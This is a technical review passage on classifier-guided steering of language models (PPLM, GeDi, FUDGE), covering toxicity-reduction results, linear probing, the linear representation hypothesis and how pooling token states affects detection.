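This experiment provides evidence about only the fourth of the five premises, and only partly. It shows that editing the key-value cache can change what a model writes about while keeping the text readable. It cannot show that a direction that detects an attribute is useful for producing it, because a word list contains no such direction.

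### Detoxification

For toxicity, Dathathri and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on comments from a public competition on toxic language and used its gradient to steer the model away from the toxic class. They did not rank the generated texts, so this test measures the effect of the gradient alone. Four volunteers labelled 50 texts per prompt from before steering and 50 from after.

Three of the prompts were single words naming groups of people. The number of toxic texts out of 50 fell from 5 to 3 with "Asians" and from 6 to 2 with "Jews", and rose from 4 to 5 with "Blacks". None of these changes is statistically significant. Across the three prompts, the total fell from 15 to 10 out of 150, which is compatible with either a useful effect or no effect.

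The other ten prompts were adversarial triggers, nonsensical strings of tokens that a search had found to make GPT-2 produce racist text. On these prompts, steering reduced the number of toxic texts from 318 of 500 (63.6 percent) to 23 (4.6 percent).

That result is hard to interpret because the search had fitted the triggers to the unmodified GPT-2, and such strings may stop working when anything in the model changes. An edit to the cache could therefore stop the triggers from working even if it didn't point away from toxicity. Random edits of the same size would have been the natural control, but Dathathri and colleagues report none.

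### The dialogue version

The following year, Madotto and colleagues applied PPLM to DialoGPT, a model trained on 147 million conversations from Reddit. Their design isolates the effect of PPLM's gradient updates better than most, because every method, including plain DialoGPT, generated ten replies and kept the one that the attribute classifier scored highest.

They trained three linear classifiers on mean-pooled final-layer states and reported their F1 scores, which combine the share of a class's texts that a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are correct. A perfect score is 100. On test data, the classifiers scored 47.0 for five grades of sentiment, 80.0 for four kinds of speech act (such as asking a question) and 90.7 for four news topics. The best specialised systems of the time scored 55.5, 86.1 and 95.4, respectively.

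Madotto (2021), in *Taming the Beast*, his doctoral thesis, gives the results for five of the attributes. The percentages are the shares of replies in which a separate classifier found the target:

| Target | F1 of the steering classifier | Plain, with ranking | PPLM, with ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 47.0 | 65.7 | 75.1 |
| Negative | 47.0 | 19.4 | 51.7 |
| Business | 90.7 | 17.4 | 47.3 |
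| Science and technology | 90.7 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
| Sport | 90.7 | 27.9 | 59.2 |

The gradient helped most where the unsteered model rarely produced the attribute. DialoGPT's replies are positive by default, probably because its makers had filtered out offensive conversations, and steering gained 32 points for negative replies but only 9 for positive ones. GPT-2 seldom wrote anything the judges called positive, and its large gain from the gradient was for positive text. The topic lists fit the same pattern. Quoting a single figure for how well PPLM controls sentiment is therefore risky, because the result depends on what the model would have written without steering.

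A classifier can evidently be mediocre at its own task and still provide a useful gradient for steering. The sentiment classifier, with an F1 of 47, increased negative replies as much as the far better topic classifier increased replies about business and sport. Much of the sentiment classifier's error presumably comes from confusing neighbouring grades, such as positive and very positive, which would do little harm to steering.

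Human judges also found PPLM's replies closer to the target than the plain model's, and their ratings of how human the replies sounded did not differ significantly. Perplexity rose from 39.6 for the plain model to 45.9 with PPLM.

In this study, PPLM worked best as a source of training data. Small modules trained to imitate its replies scored higher than PPLM itself on all five attributes in the table, including 73.1 percent for negative replies and 83.1 percent for sport. However, the model used a narrower vocabulary with these modules, and its negative replies relied heavily on words such as "horrible", "terrible" and "worst".

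### A large toxicity benchmark

Later comparisons used PPLM as the standard baseline, and all of them tested models of GPT-2's generation. The largest, *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), used 100,000 half-sentences from the web as prompts, about 22,000 of them toxic. A model continued each prompt several times, and Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer, rated the continuations. The main measure was the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

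For non-toxic prompts, this share was 48 percent with plain GPT-2, 39 percent after boosting harmless words, 23 percent after further training on non-toxic documents, and 17 percent with PPLM. For toxic prompts, the shares were 88, 80, 59 and 49 percent, in the same order.

However, PPLM was so slow, at 14 seconds per text against 0.2 for GPT-2, that it got only 10 attempts at each prompt, while the other methods got 25. With fewer attempts there are fewer chances of a toxic one. How much this matters can be bounded. If a prompt has probability $u$ of yielding ten harmless texts in a row, it has probability $u^{2.5}$ of yielding 25. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, PPLM's 17 percent would become

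$$1 - 0.83^{2.5} = 0.37.$$

Because prompts differ in risk, 37 percent is an upper limit. PPLM's like-for-like figure is between 17 and 37 percent, or between 49 and 81 percent for toxic prompts. Both ranges include the result of further training, so the benchmark does not establish whether PPLM or further training was better. It does suggest that PPLM reduces toxicity, since even the upper limits are below the plain model's 48 and 88 percent.

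The comparison is even harder to interpret because PPLM ran on GPT-2 medium and sampled from only the ten most likely tokens, while the other methods used the smallest GPT-2 and a less restrictive sampling rule. The difference in size probably matters little, because the two unmodified models were about equally toxic when prompted. *RealToxicityPrompts* does not report perplexity for PPLM, so it does not show how much fluency PPLM lost in reducing toxicity. Perspective's toxicity scores are also imperfect. They had a correlation of 0.65 with the researchers' own ratings of 100 generated texts, and they tended to be higher for African American English.

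### A faster classifier

*GeDi* replaced PPLM's one-layer classifier with a second language model of 345 million parameters, trained to write two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, depending on a code at the start. At each step, the program runs this model once with each code and uses Bayes' rule to turn the two sets of token probabilities into a class probability for every token in the vocabulary. It raises these class probabilities to the power of 30, as mentioned above, and multiplies the main model's probabilities by them. The method computes no gradients, and generation took 0.095 seconds per token, about a thirtieth of PPLM's time.

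In a human evaluation, PPLM and *GeDi* were each used to steer GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) as it continued the openings of 50 book chapters, and judges rated the tone of the results from 1 to 5. The plain model scored 3.18. PPLM scored 3.53 when aiming for positive text and 2.62 when aiming for negative. The main version of *GeDi* scored 3.65 and 1.98, a gap of 1.67 points, nearly twice PPLM's 0.91. With both methods, the text stayed about as book-like as the plain model's.

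This test used PPLM without ranking, so it again measured the effect of the gradient alone, which was moderate in both directions. The researchers had tuned PPLM's step size for the larger model and, on advice from its developers, had switched its classifier's training data from IMDb to SST-5 after weaker results with IMDb. The comparison cannot show how much of *GeDi*'s advantage comes from its steering method and how much from its classifier, which has several hundred thousand times as many parameters as PPLM's.

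### Judging a text before it is finished

A different criticism concerns what the classifier learned to predict. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, point out that PPLM optimises the attribute for the text as it stands after the next token, although the user cares about the finished text. To apply Bayes' rule to the next token, one needs the probability that the text will have the attribute once it is complete. For a text of $n$ tokens of which $i$ exist so far, that is an average over all possible endings:

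$$p(a \mid x_{1:i}) = \sum_{x_{i+1:n}} p(x_{i+1:n} \mid x_{1:i})\; p(a \mid x_{1:n}).$$

A classifier trained on whole texts estimates only the last factor. Given a fragment, it treats the fragment as if the text ended there.

A classifier trained on complete reviews might give the opening "The plot makes no sense, but" a 10 percent chance of being positive, because as a complete text it is a complaint. However, a reviewer who writes "but" at that point is usually about to say something kind, and perhaps 70 percent of reviews that begin this way turn out favourable. A controller that steers toward positive reviews will push the model toward praise immediately if it relies on the first number, but can leave the model's output unchanged if it relies on the second.

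*FUDGE* addresses this by changing the training data. Yang and Klein cut each training text after every token and give every fragment the label of the finished text, so a text of 20 tokens becomes 20 examples. A classifier trained on these learns to estimate the left-hand side of the equation. During generation, the program multiplies the probabilities of the 200 most likely tokens by the classifier's predictions and rescales the results. This led to a kind of planning. When the target was a list of words about space, the model wrote "mysterious ship", although "ship" was not on the list, because the phrase led easily to "Earth", which was.

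PPLM's sentiment classifier may have been better prepared for fragments than this criticism implies. SST-5 labels the phrases inside each sentence as well as the whole sentence, and Madotto and colleagues trained on 318,582 labelled items, far more than the number of sentences in the dataset. But each phrase's label describes only that phrase's tone. "The plot makes no sense" is labelled negative even if the sentence goes on to recommend the film, so training on phrases makes a classifier better at judging fragments but doesn't help it predict how a sentence will end.

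The problem also affects classifiers much stronger than PPLM's. When GeDi was first used against toxicity, some texts broke off mid-sentence. *GeDi* suggests that the classifier could never give an unfinished text a high score for being non-toxic, since the next word might be an insult, and that stopping early was the safest way to get a high score. Adding a constant that made "non-toxic" the default assumption fixed this.

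### An attribute that PPLM could not steer

Yang and Klein also compared the two methods directly, on poetry. The models received the first line of the closing couplet of each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had to add a second line that rhymed, kept to iambic pentameter and ended a sentence. A program checked the three conditions. *FUDGE* succeeded in 44 percent of cases, and a GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task in 21 percent. PPLM and unmodified GPT-2 never succeeded. Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45 percent of the time, mainly because the checker was strict.

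This is PPLM's worst result in any of the comparisons, but it is not good evidence for the argument about unfinished texts. Yang and Klein gave PPLM the same three predictors as *FUDGE*, for metre, rhyme and sentence endings, and added a hidden layer where necessary. PPLM's predictors for metre and rhyme were very poor even at detection. *FUDGE*'s predictors were small networks that read the text itself, whereas PPLM's used GPT-2's last hidden layer, and Yang and Klein suspect that the information is hard to extract from there. *GeDi* reports that PPLM's classifier had similar difficulty telling whether one sentence logically follows from another or contradicts it.

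## What it means for an attribute to be linearly readable

The first premise, that the attribute is linearly readable, rules out cases like PPLM's failed detectors of metre and rhyme. To state it exactly, fix a model, a layer, an attribute and a collection of texts $D$. Let $h(x)$ be the vector for text $x$, and let $y(x)$ be $+1$ if the text has the attribute and $-1$ if it lacks it. The attribute is linearly readable with error $\varepsilon$ if some $w$ and $b$ satisfy

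$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\operatorname{sign}(w\cdot h(x)+b)\neq y(x)\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) generalize this definition in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They want every claim about linearity to specify the model, layer, attribute and texts, because changing any of them can change whether the claim holds. For instance, adding and subtracting GloVe word vectors ("king" minus "man" plus "woman") solved 75 percent of the analogies in one collection, but less than 30 percent in a larger one.

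### Readable, represented and used

A classifier shows that an attribute is linearly readable if it does well on held-out texts, which it was not trained on. Success on the training texts is almost no evidence, because a linear classifier in the 1,024 dimensions of GPT-2 medium's hidden states can fit any labels for up to 1,025 texts, provided their averaged hidden states are in general position. With 50 positive and 50 negative samples, it can separate the two groups perfectly even if the labels are random.

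Saying that the model represents an attribute as a direction is a stronger claim than saying the attribute is linearly readable. It means that changing only the attribute moves the hidden state the same way in every text. Linear readability only requires that the hidden states of the two groups of texts lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary. Changing the attribute may still move the hidden state in different directions in different texts.

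A probe's accuracy cannot show whether the model uses the direction, because the probe depends only on the layers up to the one it reads. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use. Testing for use requires changing the hidden state and observing the output, and some readable attributes fail that test.

### The sentiment neuron

A network trained two years before PPLM seemed to pass all these tests. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a variant of the LSTM for a month on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte (roughly the next character) and without any sentiment labels. They then fitted linear classifiers to its final state of 4,096 numbers and noticed that most of their accuracy came from one number. A threshold on that number alone classified 92.30 percent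 of IMDb film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for all 4,096.

They then overwrote the unit while the network generated text. Holding it at +1 produced favourable reviews, and holding it at −1 produced mostly complaints. The evidence here is weaker because they print sample texts but no success rate, and some of the negative samples contain praise. They suggest the praise may appear because the training data had more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews.

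The setting was unusually favourable. A reviewer's opinion influences most of what a product review says, so tracking that opinion greatly helps a network predict the text. Sentiment is also easy to classify without a neural network. On a large set of Yelp reviews, a linear classifier using only counts of words and short phrases reached 95.64 percent accuracy, compared with 95.22 percent using the network's full state.

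### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that models store concepts in general as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) gave it a precise form in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They start from pairs of words that differ in one concept only, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". As before, $o$ is the top layer's output and $W_v$ is the output matrix's row for word $v$. The concept has a direction $u$ if, for every such pair,

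$$W_{\text{queen}}-W_{\text{king}}=\alpha\,u,\qquad \alpha>0,$$

where only $\alpha$ may differ between pairs. Dividing the two words' probabilities then gives

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})}=(W_{\text{queen}}-W_{\text{king}})\cdot o=\alpha\,u\cdot o.$$

The same weights $u$ therefore predict the choice within every pair, which makes the concept linearly readable from $o$.

Changing a concept generally takes a different vector from the one that reads it. Adding $v$ to $o$ should raise $u\cdot o$ but leave unchanged the score $u'\cdot o$ of any concept that can vary independently, such as whether the word is English or French. This requires $v\cdot u>0$ and $v\cdot u'=0$. Suppose $u=(1,0)$ and $u'=(1,1)$. Adding $u$ raises both scores by 1, so the next word becomes more likely to be French as well as female. Adding $(1,-1)$ raises the first score by 1 and leaves the second unchanged.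 Park and colleagues reconcile the two vectors by using the covariance of the model's word vectors to redefine angles so that independent concepts are at right angles. They found directions for a variety of concepts in LLaMA-2.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* why a classifier's weights and a steering vector are different kinds of object. If one coordinate of $o$ is multiplied by ten and the matching column of $W$ is divided by ten, the model's predictions stay the same. The difference between two mean hidden states becomes ten times as large along that coordinate, but the classifier's weight there, in $w$, must shrink to a tenth to keep its output the same.

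Park and colleagues' theory covers only the last layer and concepts that pairs of words can express, and the word pairs for "toxic comment" are hard to name. Experiments also tend to find the clearest linear structure in other layers. According to Lee and colleagues, probing and steering for sentiment and toxicity both work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the last, and nobody has fully explained why. PPLM's classifier uses the last layer, where the theory applies but results are usually worse.

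### Features that are not single directions

The strong version of the hypothesis, that a model represents every feature as a direction, is false. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that they could not split into simpler independent parts. They found the days of the week and the months arranged in order around circles.

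Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use these circles. For prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Engels and colleagues moved the state of "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the state to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole state.

An attribute can be linearly readable without having a direction of its own, as when its values lie on a circle. If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at $(1,0)$, the first coordinate is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and negative for the others, so a threshold of 0.8 detects Monday without error. But no single vector can be added to every day to reach the next one, because each of the seven steps points in a different direction, and together they add up to zero.

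Engels and colleagues regard the circles as linear in a looser sense, because each lies in a plane and a linear probe with two outputs can read the position on it. Other layouts are harder for linear classifiers. Lee and colleagues list a recurrent network that stores a token's position in concentric shells, and no flat boundary separates an inner shell from an outer one. All these examples are consistent with the weak version of the hypothesis, which claims only that models represent some features as directions, so almost no evidence could refute it.

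Steering with $\alpha v$ also assumes that the states between two values of an attribute are meaningful, but for weekdays they seem not to be. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved a weekday's state steadily around the circle at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. The output hardly changed near each day but changed rapidly between days. Moving halfway to the next day shifted the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move off the circle shifted it by more than an hour. As Gupta and colleagues point out, weekdays are discrete, so graded attributes may behave differently.

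### The exclusive-or case

Suppose four texts have hidden states at the points $(\pm1,\pm1)$, and each text's label is the product of its two coordinates. The texts at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ have the attribute, and the other two lack it. This is the exclusive-or problem, the simplest case in which neither coordinate alone gives any information about the label but the two together determine it.

The average of each class is $(0,0)$, so the mean difference is zero and gives no steering vector. No line classifies all four points correctly. For any score $s=w\cdot h+b$, the scores of the two positive points add up to $2b$, and so do the scores of the two negative points. A perfect classifier would need the first sum to be above zero and the second below zero. A line can classify at most three of the four points correctly, for example with $w=(1,1)$ and $b=-1$.

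Ordinary training doesn't achieve even that. When all four kinds of text are equally common, the training loss is lowest at $w=0$ and $b=0$, where the classifier gives every text a probability of 0.5. The gradient that PPLM uses for steering is then zero everywhere. The AUROC is 0.5 for every choice of $w$, including the one that classifies three points correctly.

OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on records of Othello games, provides a real example. In an experiment that Lee and colleagues describe, linear probes could tell black pieces from white ones only 62 to 75 percent of the time, but could tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's 99 percent of the time. A piece is black if it belongs to the current player and that player is black, or if neither is true. Colour is thus the exclusive-or of whose piece it is and whose turn it is, and the model stores whose piece it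 is directly.

Several attributes of text have this structure by definition:

- "Not bad" is favourable and "not good" is unfavourable, so the judgement depends on the adjective and the negation together.
- Irony reverses the apparent sentiment of a text.
- A speech supports a candidate if it praises her or attacks her opponent.
- Two sentences agree if both affirm something or both deny it. The trouble that PPLM's classifier had in recognising contradictions fits this pattern, though it may have other causes.

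The definition alone does not decide whether a linear classifier will fail, because the model may already have combined the two parts. Two hidden units are enough for the four points, since

$$\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)+\max(0,\,-x_1-x_2)-1$$

equals 1 for the positive points and −1 for the negative ones. A layer's MLP can compute this and write the result into the hidden state as a new coordinate, which later layers can read linearly. Truthfulness depends on whether a statement matches the facts, and Lee and colleagues list it among the attributes that researchers have found to be linear in Llama 2.

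### High accuracy and control tasks

A linear classifier can score well on an exclusive-or when the data are uneven. Suppose 45 percent of the texts lie at $(1,1)$, 5 percent at $(-1,-1)$, and 25 percent at each of the negative points, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. A line that misclassifies only the texts at $(-1,-1)$ scores 95 percent. If those rare positive texts are ironic compliments, the classifier gets every one wrong, and you can't tell this from the overall accuracy.

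A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself, with little help from the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A random tag has no linguistic content, so the probe can succeed only by memorising words. They define

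$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0 points. The control score shows that even this probe memorised a good deal. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its extra 0.1 point on the real task is poor evidence that the information is stored nonlinearly.

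Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a check on probe accuracy, but others have criticised it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task removes ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English but gets a single tag in the control, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control accuracy dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. This accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded given the hidden states, which avoids tuning the probe for selectivity.

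The test also measures something different when the label belongs to a whole text rather than a single word. Most words in Hewitt and Liang's test set also occurred in training, so a classifier could score well on the control by memorising their random tags. A held-out review is new, so no classifier can know its random label. The control accuracy is then only what a classifier would get by guessing the most common label, which is 50 percent for two equally frequent classes. A sentiment classifier will easily beat that, whether it learned sentiment or some habit of favourable reviewers.

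A probe can score well by guessing common labels. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained two-layer nonlinear probes on six models to predict an object's colour, counting a prediction as correct if the right word was among the probe's top ten. The probes scored between 0.82 and 0.88, while controls with shuffled labels scored between 0.88 and 0.99. There are few common colour words, so a list of ten usually contains the right one even if the probe ignores the object. In a different task, naming a word's first letter, the probe for one version of Gemma 2 scored 0.91 and the control scored 0.35, which is good evidence that the hidden states encode the letter.

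Nadaf mainly studied function vectors, which are mean differences between a model's hidden states on prompts that include worked examples of a task and on prompts that don't. Adding one makes the model perform the task. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vector worked even though the model's own output matrix, applied to the unsteered hidden states, could not recover the answer at any layer. The nonlinear probes recovered it in five of those ten. However, the vector stands for an instruction, such as "name the colour", while the probes were used to detect the answer, such as "yellow", which the model may not have computed before it received the instruction. The results therefore do not quite show that a model can use a direction nobody can read.

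### Curved boundaries and several layers

If linear classifiers missed a large part of what hidden states contain, more flexible ones should do much better. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Aggregate and conquer*, using the hidden state of the last token instead of an average. Their nonlinear method, the recursive feature machine, predicts from distances to the training examples, so it can draw curved boundaries. It also finds the directions in which small changes affect its predictions most. They applied linear and nonlinear methods to the best single layer and to all layers together, with a final linear regression to combine the layers. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were as follows, as accuracy in percent except for ToxicChat, where the figure is F1 on a scale of 100:

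| Test | One layer, linear | One layer, nonlinear | All layers, linear | All layers, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, invented answers | 92.0 | 91.6 | 92.9 | 93.7 |
| HaluEval, general | 78.6 | 82.0 | 84.0 | 84.6 |
| FAVA, invented facts | 62.6 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 68.4 |
| HaluEval-Wild, risky questions | 68.6 | 70.2 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| ToxicChat, toxic messages | 64.8 | 56.6 | 68.7 | 64.5 |

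Combining layers usually helped more than allowing curved boundaries. On the general HaluEval test, a linear method with all layers accounted for 5.4 of the 6 points gained. On ToxicChat, the nonlinear method was worse. The HaluEval-Wild figures come from test sets of only 50 questions, with error margins of five to nine points. The nonlinear method's one large success was with Llama 3.3 70B on harmful requests, where it raised the single-layer F1 from 66.9 to 85.0, but the linear method with all layers reached 82.5. If these attributes had the exclusive-or shape in every layer, with all four cases equally common, the linear methods would have stayed near chance.

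For steering, Beaglehole and colleagues took the most influential direction from each layer's nonlinear predictor and added it at that layer, so they were still steering with fixed vectors. They used these vectors to make models rewrite Python programs in JavaScript and had GPT-4o rate the results. Vectors from the nonlinear method worked best overall, and those from linear and logistic regression also beat the mean difference. For translation between human languages, all methods did about equally well.

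They also trained the nonlinear method on Amazon ratings from one to five and used the resulting vectors to steer reviews of 100 everyday items. Changing the steering strength produced moderate ratings as well as extreme ones, so there seem to be meaningful intermediate points between good and bad reviews, unlike between Monday and Tuesday.

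## What averaging over tokens keeps and loses

Beaglehole and colleagues used the hidden state of only the last token of each text, so their results do not test the second premise. Whether an attribute survives averaging depends mostly on how many of the text's tokens carry it and how long the text is.

### Averaging states and averaging scores

As the first worked example showed, the average of a linear classifier's token scores equals its score for the average hidden state. This is no longer true if a sigmoid turns each token's score into a probability before averaging. In that example, the token scores of −1.5, 0 and 4.5 become 0.18, 0.50 and 0.99, which average 0.56, but applying the sigmoid to the text's score of 1 gives 0.73.

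A single token can affect the result much more when the sigmoid is applied after averaging than before. Suppose 99 tokens score −1 and one scores 150. The average score is 0.51, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.62. If the sigmoid is applied to each token first, the high-scoring token can add at most 0.01 to the average, and the result is 0.28. The linear classifier averages first, so it adds up the strength of the evidence, whereas applying the sigmoid first is closer to counting the tokens with positive scores.

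Training a mean-pooled classifier fits only the average score of each text to its label, not the scores of individual tokens. The token scores can therefore mislead anyone who uses them to find where the attribute appears in a text. For example, a comma may score high because of the clause before it.

### How word order gets into an average

An average ignores the order of the vectors that go into it. Before the first layer, each token still has its starting vector, so mean pooling amounts to counting words, and "the dog bit the man" has the same average as "the man bit the dog". GPT-2 also adds a vector for each position, but these have the same total in all texts of the same length, so they don't distinguish the two sentences.

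From the first layer on, attention mixes information about earlier tokens into each state, so the state of "bad" after "not" differs from its state after "very". If a layer has combined the adjective with the negation and written the result into the hidden state, as in the exclusive-or example, the adjective can contribute to the average with the correct sign. The average can therefore reflect word order even though it ignores the order of the states.

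Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) show in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* how quickly information moves between tokens. They gave language models multi-step arithmetic problems, replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one in some of them, and used probes to detect the error. Before the first layer, a probe on the last token had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, since that token was the same with and without the error. One layer later, its AUROC had risen by about 0.4. Mean-pooled probes were informative even in shallow layers, presumably because the wrong number was among the averaged tokens. At the best layer and with the better pooling method, every model reached an AUROC of at least 0.98, and a mean-pooled probe reached the highest, 0.997.

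However, a token's hidden state can reflect only that token and the ones before it. In "Brilliant, if you enjoy watching paint dry", the model computes the state of "Brilliant" without using the rest of the sentence. That state probably scores as praise, and it stays in the average, so later tokens have to outweigh it.

The last token doesn't have this problem, because its state can depend on the whole text. For this reason, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues read only that token when they trained probes on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), and they note that most probing studies do the same. But a single state can hold limited information, and the model uses it mainly to predict the next token. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues argue in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) that each state holds a compressed and filtered version of what came before, and that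 pooling recovers information that no single position retains.

### Dilution

Suppose $k$ of a text's $T$ tokens carry the attribute, and each scores $s$ points higher than it otherwise would. The score of the text then rises by

$$\frac{ks}{T}.$$

Suppose a short insult spans $k=10$ tokens and raises each token's score by $s=5$. The average score then rises by 0.5 in a text of 100 tokens and by 0.005 in one of 10,000. If the average would otherwise have been −0.25, the insult changes the short text's classification but barely changes the long text's score.

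A smaller signal would do no harm if the noise shrank equally fast. Let the scores of ordinary tokens vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$. Their average then varies with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt T$, and the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\frac{ks/T}{\sigma/\sqrt T}=\frac{ks}{\sigma\sqrt T}.$$

For $\sigma=2$ this gives 2.5 at 100 tokens and 0.25 at 10,000. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the AUROC drops from 0.96 to 0.57. These figures compare texts of equal length, so choosing a better threshold for long texts would not help.

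Assuming that token scores are independent is optimistic, because the tokens of a text share a subject and a style. If the scores of any two tokens have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is $\sigma^2(\rho+(1-\rho)/T)$, which never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$ however long the text is. Even a correlation of 0.01 lowers the ratio at 10,000 tokens from 0.25 to 0.025, and the AUROC to 0.51.

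An attribute that runs through the whole text instead becomes easier to detect as the text gets longer. If a fixed share $q$ of the tokens carries it, the signal stays at $qs$ while the noise shrinks, so the signal-to-noise ratio grows with $\sqrt T$. With a tenth of the tokens affected and independent scores, the ratio rises from 2.5 at 100 tokens to 25 at 10,000. Mean pooling is therefore much better suited to detecting the tone of a review than a single threat in a long letter.

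Dilution is even desirable when measuring how much of a text has the attribute. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) assembled ten-sentence paragraphs in which a varying number of sentences dealt with environmental, social or governance matters. Across the twelve combinations of four models and three topics, the rank correlation between the number of these sentences and the score of a mean-pooled probe ranged from 0.82 to 0.93. For probes that used whichever pooling method had classified single sentences best, it ranged from 0.61 to 0.89.

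### One new token during generation

A classifier that steers generation has to judge the text again after every token. If the average score of the first $T-1$ tokens is $\bar s_{T-1}$ and the next token scores $s_T$, the new average is

$$\bar s_T=\bar s_{T-1}+\frac{s_T-\bar s_{T-1}}{T}.$$

When the average so far is zero, the $T$-th token moves it by only $1/T$ of its own score, so the running average responds slowly to a change of tone. Suppose 200 tokens have an average score of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, and the model then writes a hostile sentence of 20 tokens scoring −3 each. The average falls to 1.55 and the probability to 0.82, so the classifier still rates the text as clearly positive. If the text instead opens with 100 tokens scoring −1 each, the model has to write more than 50 tokens scoring +2 before the average turns positive. A controller that follows the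 average will keep pushing for praise until then, even if every new sentence is already favourable.

One could limit the average to the last 20 tokens, so that each new token always makes up a twentieth of the average. The classifier would then lose information from earlier text, except what attention has carried into the recent hidden states.

### Different texts with the same average

Averaging can remove a signal completely as well as dilute it. For example, a model might represent each of the two remarks in a restaurant review with a hidden state that has two coordinates. The first coordinate is 1 for a remark about the food and −1 for one about the service, and the second is 1 for praise and −1 for a complaint. A review that praises the food and complains about the service has the states $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. A review with the opposite opinions has the states $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$.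 Both reviews average to $(0,0)$, so the average doesn't distinguish them.

Both reviews have the same average, so no classifier on the average can determine whether the customer liked the food, however many layers it has. This is worse than the exclusive-or problem in the previous section, where each text mapped to a different point and a small nonlinear network could separate the classes. The problem can be fixed only before averaging, for example if the model represents "praise of the food" in a separate coordinate.

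The two reviews differ in how their coordinates vary together. The average product of the first and second coordinates is 1 in one review and −1 in the other, and this average is an entry of the covariance matrix. Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* (Dooms, Wang and Pearce, 2026) gives a biological example. Some proteins bind to RNA only where a particular sequence sits exactly on a loop. A mean-pooled classifier can't distinguish an RNA molecule with the sequence on the loop from one where the sequence and the loop are in different places.

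They propose covariance pooling, which replaces the average state with the average of all products of pairs of coordinates:

$$C=\frac1T\sum_t h_t h_t^{\top}.$$

They don't subtract the mean, so $C$ is strictly a second moment. For GPT-2 medium it would contain more than half a million distinct numbers. Goodfire's version therefore first projects each state to two much shorter vectors, using matrices $L$ and $R$ that it learns, and averages the products of their entries:

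$$M=\frac1T\sum_t (L^{\top}h_t)(R^{\top}h_t)^{\top}.$$

A linear classifier on $M$ is equivalent to giving each token a quadratic score and averaging the scores. It can tell the two restaurant reviews apart, but it dilutes relevant tokens as much as ordinary mean pooling does, because ten relevant tokens among 10,000 still get only a thousandth of the total weight.

In a small-scale check by Dooms and colleagues on NTv3, a model of DNA, covariance pooling explained 52.9 percent more of the variance than mean pooling when predicting 39 measured signals along the genome. The gain on text looks smaller. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a language model's forecast of a news event would prove correct. For GLM-4.7-Flash, their best covariance probe had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.768 for the mean-pooled probe they recommend. For a model trained for forecasting, covariance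 probes ranked the answers about as well as attention-based probes and gave more accurate probabilities.

How often do real texts have similar averages and different covariances? Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured this for text encoders, models that turn a text into a single vector for purposes such as search. Their measure is

$$(1-d_\mu)\,d_\Sigma,$$

where $d_\mu$ is the distance between two texts' averages and $d_\Sigma$ the distance between their covariances, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It is high when the averages nearly coincide but the covariances don't. Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, BERT, an older general-purpose model, had a mean of 0.396. GTE, a version of BERT with further training as an encoder, had 0.018.

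Hara and colleagues attribute the improvement to concentration, meaning that the states of a text's tokens lie close together in GTE's last layers, so the average summarizes each of them well. They prove that attention can cause concentration in a simplified transformer, because it mixes the other tokens' states into each token's state. The mixing that brings word order into the average therefore also reduces how much information averaging loses.

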